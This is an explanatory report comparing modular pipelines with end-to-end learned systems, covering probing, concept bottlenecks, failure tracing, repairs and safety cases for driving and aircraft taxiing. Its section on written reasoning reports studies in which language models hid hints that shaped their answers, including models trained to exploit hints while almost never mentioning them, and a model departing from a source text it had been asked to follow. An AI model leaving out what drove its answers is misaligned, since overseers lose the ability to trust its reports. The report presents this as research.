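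Papi and colleagues found nearly the opposite in translation, where most speech language models held up at least as well as cascades against background voices. The studies tested different models on different tasks. A few correctly recognised words may be enough to classify a sentence, but translating it requires nearly all of them. In either case, agreement on clean speech does not reliably predict whether two systems will fail together in noise.

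### Looking for the transcript inside

Matching answers do not show how a model reaches them, so Billa also looked inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with the logit lens. This method applies the model's output layer to the activations at a middle layer, which gives the words the model would write if it stopped there. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task itself the way a probe can.

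In Ultravox, almost none of these words matched the transcript up to layer 12, but 34% did by layer 31, including recognisable phrases such as "the House of Commons". In Qwen2-Audio, the share of matching words peaked at 23% in layer 28, with fragments in several languages.

Billa then gave the words from Ultravox's layer 31 to a fresh copy of its language model, as if they were a transcript. On news topics, agreement between the copy's answers and Ultravox's was 0.94, because a word like "football" is often enough to identify the topic. On opinions, agreement was 0.14, and the copy was right 51.3% of the time, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox. Ultravox must have used information missing from this rough text, such as a "not" that reverses the meaning.

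To test whether the models needed the internal text, Billa erased it. An eraser finds the directions in the activations from which a linear probe could read a chosen property, and removes them. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the simplest version replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Billa's method, LEACE, does this for many directions and is designed to change the activations as little as possible. It ran at nine layers at once so that the models could not recover the erased property from an unchanged layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

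| Property erased | Directions | Ultravox, news | Ultravox, opinions | Qwen2-Audio, news | Qwen2-Audio, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Identity of the first word | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sequence of characters | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counts of each character | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 35.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
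| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

Billa concludes that both models need their text representations. The random control shows that removing 159 directions does not by itself cause a collapse. But a model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess, and would be right about 25% of the time on news and 50% on opinions. After text was erased, all but one of the scores were below those levels. The models had probably stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because the erasure continued while they wrote and removed directions they needed to produce any text.

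The random control is also weak, because removing 159 random directions from a space of about 4,096 dimensions removes only about 4% of the activity on average, while removing directions chosen to predict text may remove far more. A stricter control would remove equally active directions unrelated to text. The erasure results are therefore good evidence that the models depend on text-like activations, but weaker evidence that they depend on an internal transcript of the recording.

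Information can be present in a network but hardly used, as with pitch and loudness in Ultravox. A probe could still predict loudness from Ultravox's last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Yet erasing both properties lowered the model's accuracy on emotion only from 40.8% to 37.7%. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 25.5%, but random erasure lowered it further, to 19.1%, so that drop is hard to interpret.

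### Replacing activations instead of erasing them

Activation patching is often more informative than erasure. Researchers run a network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes as expected given the information in the inserted activations, the change is less likely to be the result of simply breaking the network.

Glazer and colleagues used a version of this to test the usual view that Whisper's encoder handles sound and its decoder supplies context. They made 700 recordings in which an unexpected word replaced a similar-sounding likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 cases. The researchers then mixed activations from white noise into one component at a time. Changing an encoder component restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and changing a decoder component did so in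 126.

The encoder was therefore already using context, so its output was not a pure record of sound. The test does not show exactly where the expectation arises, because noise in one component can disturb everything after it.

Some learned parts match no stage in the old pipeline. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and Glazer and colleagues traced much of this repetition to a single attention head, one of 640 small units that determine which information the decoder uses. Intervening on that head alone suppressed 78.1% of the repetition in recordings prone to it.

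### English or shared concepts in the middle

A pipeline built around an English language model could answer a Dutch question by translating it into English, answering it, and translating the answer back into Dutch. Multilingual language models may do something similar. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a common account in which early layers map the input to a shared space of concepts, middle layers process those concepts, and later layers express the result in the output language.

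Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers of multilingual language models really work in English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that these layers are largely centred on English, but that non-lexical words do not necessarily pass through English and that models differ. The logit lens can exaggerate the role of English because it expresses every activation as a word. If a shared concept of a cat lies slightly closer to "cat" than to the Dutch "kat", the lens gives the English word even though the concept belongs to both languages.

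Patching can change the concept a model outputs without changing the output language. *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a 2024 study of the language model Llama 2, took activations for "book" from one translation prompt and put them into another that asked for the Chinese word for "lemon". Replacing activations in layers 0 to 15 made the model favour the Chinese word for "book", as expected if it handles concept and language separately. With replacements from layer 16 on, it still favoured the Chinese word for "lemon".

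That favours shared concepts, but it does not show that the middle layers lack language-specific features. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that these features are represented "everywhere". *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes that English appears as the internal language in models trained mostly on English, while models trained differently show other patterns. It also examines whether the probes behind these findings agree when applied to the same activations.

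### Using a rebuilt stage as an inspection point

The evidence engineers need depends on how they want to use the stage. A probe used as an alarm only has to predict failures, whether or not the network uses the information. Glazer and colleagues trained one that separated Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones with 93.4% accuracy. That could help an operator decide which transcripts to check, although moderate errors are probably harder to detect. The same method reached only 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio on the same collection of recordings.

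Explaining or correcting a decision also requires that the probe beat a suitable control and that replacing the internal value change the output in the predicted way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines these tests on language models. It patches in activations from intermediate reasoning steps and uses probes to predict which activations will lead to success.

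Activations from early steps are labelled successful more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the reasoning was. The study therefore trains control probes on success labels shuffled among activations from the same position. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes trained on the real labels beat these controls. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

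The tests also have to cover the conditions in which the network will be used, including noise, and check for other paths to the output. If two parts of a driving network each estimate the speed of the vehicle ahead, correcting one estimate may not change the output.

A stage that passes all these tests can still move when the network is trained again, because the final loss depends only on the output. Suppose one layer computes $f(x)$, the next computes $g$ from it, and $R$ is any reversible rearrangement of the values between them. Then

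$$g(f(x)) = (g \circ R^{-1})\big((R \circ f)(x)\big)$$

The two versions give identical outputs, so their loss is the same. If $R$ swaps two units, a probe that read speed from one of them will read something else. Tenney and colleagues kept BERT fixed while training their probes so that the training could not change BERT's representations to suit the task.

Where a stage appears in the network also depends on the design. Billa's character probe could recover about half of the text at the entrance to Qwen2-Audio's language model, but only 3% at the same point in Ultravox, where the share rose to 20% by the last layer. Probing only the entrance would have missed most of the text that could be recovered from Ultravox.

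Engineers therefore have to refit the probe and repeat the patching test after each round of training. An auxiliary loss could keep the value readable in a chosen place, but later layers could still stop using it.

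## Whether separate stages are easier to inspect, test and repair

Engineers who probe an end-to-end network have to look for its internal stages again after every round of training. A pipeline is supposed to spare them this work, because its designers choose and name the interfaces in advance. Dong and colleagues state the usual case: people can check a pipeline's intermediate results, such as boxes around detected vehicles, while an end-to-end network has none to check. In full, the argument needs four premises:

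1. An interface means what its label says.
2. Engineers can test a stage on its own.
3. They can trace a failure to one stage.
4. Repairing that stage leaves the rest of the system working as before.

Unlike an undivided network, a pipeline has stages that learn separately and pass each other outputs that people can read. Either property could make a pipeline easier to inspect, test or repair, so the most useful evidence comes from systems that have only one of them.

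### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has two stages and a readable interface. One stage predicts named concepts, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. The other sees only those predictions and gives the answer, such as the severity of arthritis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made such models from ordinary networks by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept. They trained them in three ways:

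- **Independent:** each stage learns from correct labels, so the answer stage practises on true concepts.
- **Sequential:** the concept stage learns first, and the answer stage then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both stages learn together, with a weight $\lambda$ on the concept losses.

The table gives errors on 36,369 X-rays labelled with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, with arthritis graded from 0 to 3. The ordinary network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read concepts from it.

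| Training | Arthritis grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The readable interface did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. On birds, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with separate training. In both tasks, reading a concept from the interface was more accurate than probing for it afterwards.

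A radiologist can also correct a wrong concept and rerun the answer stage. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its answer stage had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts, so its scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

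Labelled concepts also helped when backgrounds changed, whether or not the stages were trained separately. In one test, each bird species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent models.

### When the scores carry more than their labels

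If a concept score contains only the information its label describes, a model limited to one concept should predict no better than someone who knows that concept's true value. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the X-rays, one concept at a time, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* Predictions from the true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts, so a single score labelled as one feature of the knee contained most of the information the model used to predict the arthritis grade. The separately trained versions had errors close to those of predictions from the true values.

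Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two forms of it using mutual information. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the right answer. Leakage is present if

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \quad\text{or}\quad I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

That is, the score contains more information about the answer, or about some other concept, than the true value does.

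A small experiment shows how a score can carry more information than its label indicates. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) drew three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The interface had scores for the signs of only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. The two true signs determine the answer only when they agree. In a quarter of comparisons, they determine the answer for neither case, so the best possible AUC with only the true signs is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.875$. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Scores of 0.7 and 0.95 both count as "positive", so the difference between them can encode the sign of the missing number.

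Separate training reduces leakage but does not always remove it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, then fixed it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept labels were useless and guessing would be right half the time. The second network was right 69% of the time. The probability of being a 4 depends on how much the image resembles a 4, so it contains some information about which other digit the image shows.

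Parisini and colleagues point out that independent training with yes-or-no concepts rules out leakage by definition. The answer stage learns only from the correct concept values, and in use it receives only a yes or no for each concept. The concept scores may still come from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods to map which parts of a photograph affected each score. In both jointly and independently trained models, the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird. They suspect that the mapping methods may partly explain this result.

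Leakage matters most when somebody acts on the label. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model has learned to encode spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

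### Whether some leakage is worth having

A strict interface limits a model to the information in its list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are usually incomplete, so an accurate model needs another way to pass information through. With only 22 labelled attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A jointly trained model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% and predicted the 22 attributes about as accurately.

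A leaky model can still respond properly to corrections, but only if it learns to during training. Several leaky designs hardly improved when given the true attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a loss for the model's answer after all its concept scores are replaced with true values. With a strong weight on this loss, the models improved steadily as they received more corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five interface values that mattered most to them for each species were also in the independent model's top five. The average overlap was 4.5 between two independent models with different random starting points, and 2.0 between the independent model and the leaky model without the extra loss.

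This is a good argument for correcting a leaky model, but a weaker one for interpreting it. The 22 named attributes give at best a partial explanation, and they don't show what the other 500 units contributed to the extra 26 points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations will be partial, but leaves aside the concern that leaked information may encourage shortcuts that fail in new conditions.

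Engineers can at least check how much information about the answer leaks through the concept scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the answer. If a model trained on them still beats guessing, its concept scores must be carrying information about the answer that did not come from the labels. The paper's own model passed this test, while a design that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

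On this evidence, the first premise holds for a pipeline whose stages are trained separately and pass definite values to one another. A readable label is not enough by itself, because joint training can change what the labelled number represents.

### Written reasoning as an interface

A language model's written reasoning is an interface that anyone can read, but the model can also compute things that it never writes down. Rewards for individual reasoning steps, discussed earlier, can make each step more correct, but the text may still omit some of what led to the answer.

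In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's included it 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

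Training models on the final answer did little to make their reasoning mention the hints they used. When Anthropic trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, mentions of the hint became more common at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the training rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hint over 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Rewarding the answer does not train the model to describe its reasoning accurately, much as a loss on the arthritis grade does not train it to score bone spurs accurately.

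Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later gave similar hints to 12 models with downloadable weights and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Part of the difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young cites a comparison in which three automatic methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The figure for any single model is therefore uncertain.

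Many models write a long "thinking" passage before a shorter answer, and it also matters which of the two people see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, only the thinking passage mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

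An account can leave something out without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text must omit much of what a network computes. In some settings, a larger computing budget raised the rate at which the written steps mentioned a hint to as much as 90%. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written steps even when those steps never mentioned it.

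The strongest evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from tasks that a model cannot do without it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that Anthropic's hints were so easy to use that the models didn't need to write about them. METR set mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own and added clues that took some working out. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. Across 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three where the text plausibly left out both the working and the clue.

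This result depends on a lenient standard, which accepted either a mention of the clue or all the main steps of working it out. Under a stricter standard that required a mention, the models were unreliable even with hard clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made mentions more common.

Written reasoning is thus a fairly reliable record of the steps a model has to write down, but it can't be relied on to include everything that influenced the model. The concept experiments fit the same rule, which is that an interface can be trusted to the extent that the information has no other route to the answer. A concept model that passes only yes-or-no values is designed to block other routes.

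### Testing a stage on its own

Engineers can test a pipeline's vehicle detector without driving the car, but the score may be a poor guide to how well the car will drive. The usual measure, mean average precision (mAP), counts false detections and missed objects wherever they occur. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) note in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that a detector that always reports a non-existent car directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that reports it 30 metres behind. The first error would make the car brake unnecessarily, while the second would hardly affect its driving.

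They therefore scored detectors by how much their errors changed a plan. They trained a planner on recorded city drives to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and the positions of nearby objects. It runs once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and the score is the difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_t \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_t \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

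Here $x_t$ is the car's position at time $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose that, at one moment, the planner assigns a 90% chance to driving on and 10% to stopping when given the true objects. A falsely detected car behind might change these to 88% and 12%, for a divergence of $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.88}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.12}\approx 0.002$. A falsely detected car ahead might change them to 10% and 90%, for a divergence of about 1.76.

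When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes, their new score got worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while a hand-designed detection score hardly changed. In scenes where the new score disagreed with standard ones, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time. But when the researchers shifted, resized or deleted boxes at random, the new score and the hand-designed one got worse together. An ordinary detection score is therefore a reasonable guide when errors are random, but a poor one when a detector tends to miss the vehicles that matter most.

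The better test involves the planner as well as the detector. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that a score of this kind may change with the planner, so engineers should compare only scores from the same planner and verify that planner first. Philion and colleagues' planner was also rough, with an average error of 1.27 metres, and their method assumes that other vehicles do not react.

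Testing a stage separately is still useful because engineers can run a detector on thousands of recorded scenes, repeat the test exactly and avoid the cost of driving. Testing a later stage this way requires an interface that accepts true values in place of predicted ones. UniAD's later stages read learned vectors, so engineers can't simply give them a correct list of vehicles, even though the system can produce one. Separate training isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the substitution safer because a planner trained on true objects has already seen such inputs.

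### Tracing a failure to one stage

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tried to find the stage at fault in a pipeline that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words that match the picture and scores each one. A language model, which never sees the picture, turns the words into up to 500 captions. A reranker then compares these captions with the picture and picks one. A different team had designed the pipeline and trained each stage separately, and people could read everything that passed between the stages.

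Even so, many failures had no single cause. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence over better ones. A different output from any of the three stages might have prevented the mistake.

Nushi and colleagues tested how much the captions would improve if a given stage worked better, rather than which stage was to blame. They paid people online to correct each stage's output, fed the corrections back into the pipeline, and had other people judge the new captions. On 1,000 photographs, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's output improved the results by 18%, correcting the language model's by 3%, and correcting the reranker's by 27%. The designers had expected the detector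 to matter more than the reranker, so the experiment would have changed what they worked on.

Testing the stages one at a time can mislead engineers. If the detector in an image-captioning pipeline misses a skateboard, and the reranker would reject any caption that mentions one, correcting either stage alone still leaves the skateboard out of the final caption. Engineers then have to test combinations of corrections, and three stages with one possible correction each give eight versions of the pipeline.

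Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, offer an automatic alternative for pipelines that classify images. For each stage, they fix one of its $m$ possible algorithms at a time and tune everything else. If $E_j$ is the lowest error with algorithm $j$ and $E^*$ is the lowest error overall, the stage's contribution is

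$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}E_j - E^*$$

If the lowest errors with three algorithms are 10%, 12% and 20%, and no other result is below 10%, the contribution is 4 points, the gap between the 14% average and the 10% minimum. This figure measures how much the choice of algorithm matters on average, and it depends on which alternatives are on the list. Adding a fourth algorithm with an error of 30% would double the contribution to 8 points without any change to the pipeline in use. The figure also doesn't show why the pipeline failed on a particular image.

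Engineers can also trace failures in an undivided network by changing its input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma gave the range of a short random-number function as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars. It finds the part of the input that triggers a failure, but not the part of the network that an engineer should repair.

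Karvonen and colleagues asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that describe a network's activations in words than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions included a causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. The researchers left out methods that change activations, such as patching, because these could have produced the answer directly.

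The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Often no single stage of a pipeline is responsible for an error, but people can correct one interface value, run the later stages again and measure the effect. They can do this because the interface is readable. Separate training also helps when the later stages have learned from correct values, as they did in the independent concept models.

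### Whether a repair stays local

Nushi and colleagues also found corrections that made captions worse. In one photograph, a teddy bear wore glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When people removed that word, the detector's output became correct but the caption became less accurate, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and generated a caption about a person instead.

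Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had described the same problem in large commercial systems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They call it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. A learned stage finds the best way to combine its input signals, so a change in one can alter how much weight it should give to all the others. They also describe chains in which each model learns to correct the output of the one before, so making one model more accurate can make the whole system less accurate.

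Suppose a detector reports every distance 10% too short, and a planner has learned from its reports. When the detector reports 18 metres, the planner correctly acts as if the vehicle ahead were 20 metres away. If an engineer repairs the detector, it reports 20 metres for the same vehicle, and the planner acts as if the vehicle were about 22 metres away and brakes late. A planner trained on true distances would brake too early before the repair and correctly after it. The X-ray models involved the same trade-off, because the independent version was slightly less accurate with its own predicted concepts but the most accurate with corrected ones.

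Some repairs to pipelines stay local. In speech recognition, engineers can replace the external language model without retraining the recogniser, though they usually have to choose new weights for combining the scores. In a pipeline that runs in one direction, a repair also cannot affect earlier stages, so an engineer who changes the reranker doesn't have to test the detector again.

An end-to-end network has no such boundary when training adjusts all its weights. The usual repair is to collect examples of the failure and train on them. The average score may rise while some inputs that used to work begin to fail. A network that goes from 900 to 920 correct answers out of 1,000 may have fixed 50 mistakes and made 30 new ones, so it would be worse for a user who relied on those 30 answers.

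Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can measurably worsen a model's performance elsewhere. When Mei and colleagues adapted Whisper to one collection of conversations, it became worse on recordings from another source. Training meant to change general behavior may have side effects that are harder to notice. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that language models sometimes fail to follow a source text they were asked to work from, and attributes this to alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe. With sources of one type, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning passages that the source was misinformation before departing from it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot establish that alignment training was the cause.

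Direct editing aims to change one behaviour by altering a few weights. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $k$ by a matrix $W$, and suppose that an engineer wants the input $k^*$ to produce $v^*$. The smallest change that achieves this is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

The output for any other input $k$ then changes by $(v^*-Wk^*)$ times $\frac{k^{*\top}k}{k^{*\top}k^*}$, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. Suppose the layer has one output with weights $(2, 1)$, so that the input $(1, 0)$ gives 2, and the engineer wants it to give 5. The edit changes the weights to $(5, 1)$. The input $(0, 1)$ has no overlap with $(1, 0)$ and still gives 1, but the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ unintentionally goes from 2.0 to 3.8. ROME, a 2022 method for editing single facts in language models, uses a refined version of this formula that changes the outputs for typical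 inputs less.

An edit can also change too little. If an engineer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy, but the editing formula doesn't ensure this. Targeted changes work best when a fault has a narrow cause, such as the single attention head that causes much of Whisper's repetition.

Engineers can keep a repair local in a jointly trained system by freezing the weights of every other part, but the changed part may still not work well with the rest. The replacement planner CLAP-AD, for example, greatly improved UniAD's driving score but slightly lowered TFv6's. Keeping a repair local therefore depends mainly on leaving the other stages unchanged, which is routine when stages are trained separately. A readable interface helps engineers predict whether those stages will work with the change, but they still have to test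 the whole system to find out.

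## Tracing requirements and assuring a system with learned parts

Testing a repaired system shows how it behaves in the situations engineers tried. The maker of a car or an aircraft must also give regulators good reason to trust it in other situations, and does so with an assurance case, often called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the evidence traditionally depends on traceability, meaning records that link each requirement to the design that meets it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

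### Following one requirement

Engineers first turn a requirement such as "brake for a pedestrian in the path" into a measurable one. For example, a car travelling at up to 10 metres per second must stop before it reaches a pedestrian who steps into its path at least 20 metres ahead. The engineers then divide the work among the stages of a pipeline.

| Stage | Its share of the requirement | Where the link leads |
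|---|---|---|
| Detector | Report the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds | Network weights, training images and test scores |
| Planner | Order full braking within 0.1 seconds of the report | A few lines of code, with a test for each condition |
| Brakes | Within 0.1 seconds of the order, start slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second | Brake software and track measurements |

An engineer can follow the planner's links from the requirement to the code, or from a line of code back to the requirement it meets. If the time limit changes, the links show which code and tests need to be reviewed.

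The trace from requirements to implementation breaks at the detector, because no particular weight implements "pedestrian" and nobody can write a complete definition of the word. The definition would have to include a wheelchair user, a crouching child and a worker hidden behind a sheet of plywood, but exclude a life-size poster. Labelled images take the place of that definition. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that engineers typically train such networks on labelled data without formal requirements.

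Engineers can still link the requirement to labelling instructions, to groups of images and to the test results for each group. These links show where the evidence is weak. If a detector finds the wheelchair user in all 300 test images that contain one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

A gap in the requirements can be as dangerous as a poor detector. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had kept reclassifying her and had not been designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Investigators could work this out partly because the pipeline had recorded how it classified her, and where it predicted she would go, at each moment before the crash.

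In an undivided network, the trace breaks earlier because there is no detector to which engineers can assign the limit of 0.3 seconds. Only the requirement on the whole car remains, and engineers can link it only to the whole network and to tests of the whole car. Adding an output that marks pedestrians gives them something to test, but it supports the trace only if the planned path depends on that output. Information can reach the path by other routes, as it did in the leaky concept models.

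### Contracts between stages

A contract states what a stage may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output. The assume-guarantee rule joins two contracts into one:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\ \text{stage 1}\ \langle G\rangle \qquad \langle G\rangle\ \text{stage 2}\ \langle P\rangle}{\langle A\rangle\ \text{stage 1, then stage 2}\ \langle P\rangle}$$

If stage 1 guarantees $G$ whenever assumption $A$ holds, and stage 2 guarantees property $P$ whenever $G$ holds, then the two stages together guarantee $P$ whenever $A$ holds.

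In the pedestrian example, under $A$ the car travels at no more than 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian is in clear view at least 20 metres ahead and not walking towards the car. $G$ is a report within 0.3 seconds. The planner and brakes add at most 0.2 seconds, so the car travels up to 5 metres before it starts to slow down. It then needs at most $10^2/(2\times 5) = 10$ metres to stop. The car therefore stops within 15 metres, at least 5 metres short of the pedestrian, so $P$ holds.

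An engineer can now replace the detector without redoing this calculation, as long as the new one still meets $G$. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) describe this as the benefit of fixed interfaces, which let teams assure and upgrade one stage without assuring the whole system again. They add that single learned systems lack this module-by-module validation.

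They also identify a limit that applies to pipelines. Newer driving systems let prediction and planning influence each other, because other drivers react to what the car does. For example, a car may plan to pull out because it predicts that an approaching van will give way, and predict this because it plans to pull out. Both values may be valid at the interface, but each stage's guarantee depends on the other's, so the rule can't be used to prove anything about the two stages together.

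### Errors that persist from frame to frame

A learned detector will not meet its guarantee every time, so engineers need a version of the rule with probabilities. Among encounters that satisfy $A$, let $\varepsilon_1$ be the highest probability that the detector breaks $G$, and $\varepsilon_2$ the highest probability that the car fails to stop even though $G$ held. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

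If the detector fails to meet its guarantee in at most 5 of every 10,000 encounters and the rest of the car fails in at most 1, the car fails to stop in at most 6. This bound holds even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together, whereas the much smaller bounds that come from multiplying failure probabilities require the failures to be nearly independent.

The hard part is measuring $\varepsilon_1$. Engineers often test detectors on separate images, but the guarantee concerns a whole encounter on video. Say the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and breaks its guarantee only if it misses the first ten frames, which take about 0.3 seconds. If each frame were an independent trial, the probability would be

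$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

But whatever caused the first miss, such as a dark coat or a low sun, is usually still there in the next frame. Suppose that after one miss the detector has a 90% chance of missing again. The probability is then

$$0.05 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.019$$

The miss rate per frame is still 5%, but the guarantee now fails in about one encounter in 50 instead of one in ten trillion. Engineers can avoid this mistake by counting failures per recorded encounter, but then a thousand frames of one pedestrian count as one test.

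### Verifying an aircraft taxiing system

A series of studies of TaxiNet shows what these methods can do with a real network. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From camera images of the ground ahead, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. Boeing supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its angle to the line must not exceed 35 degrees.

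Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify the 24-layer network together with the camera and the weather. They instead worked out what its estimates would have to be for the rest of the system to stay safe:

1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a system with a limited number of states. The smallest version has three positions across the taxiway and three headings.
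2. They gave the controller perfect estimates and checked that no sequence of moves broke either safety property. This step would have exposed faults in the controller itself.
3. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest assumption, which excludes only the sequences of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state.

The network can satisfy the assumption without always being accurate. When the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. One of these wrongly places the aircraft in the centre, but the controller still turns left.

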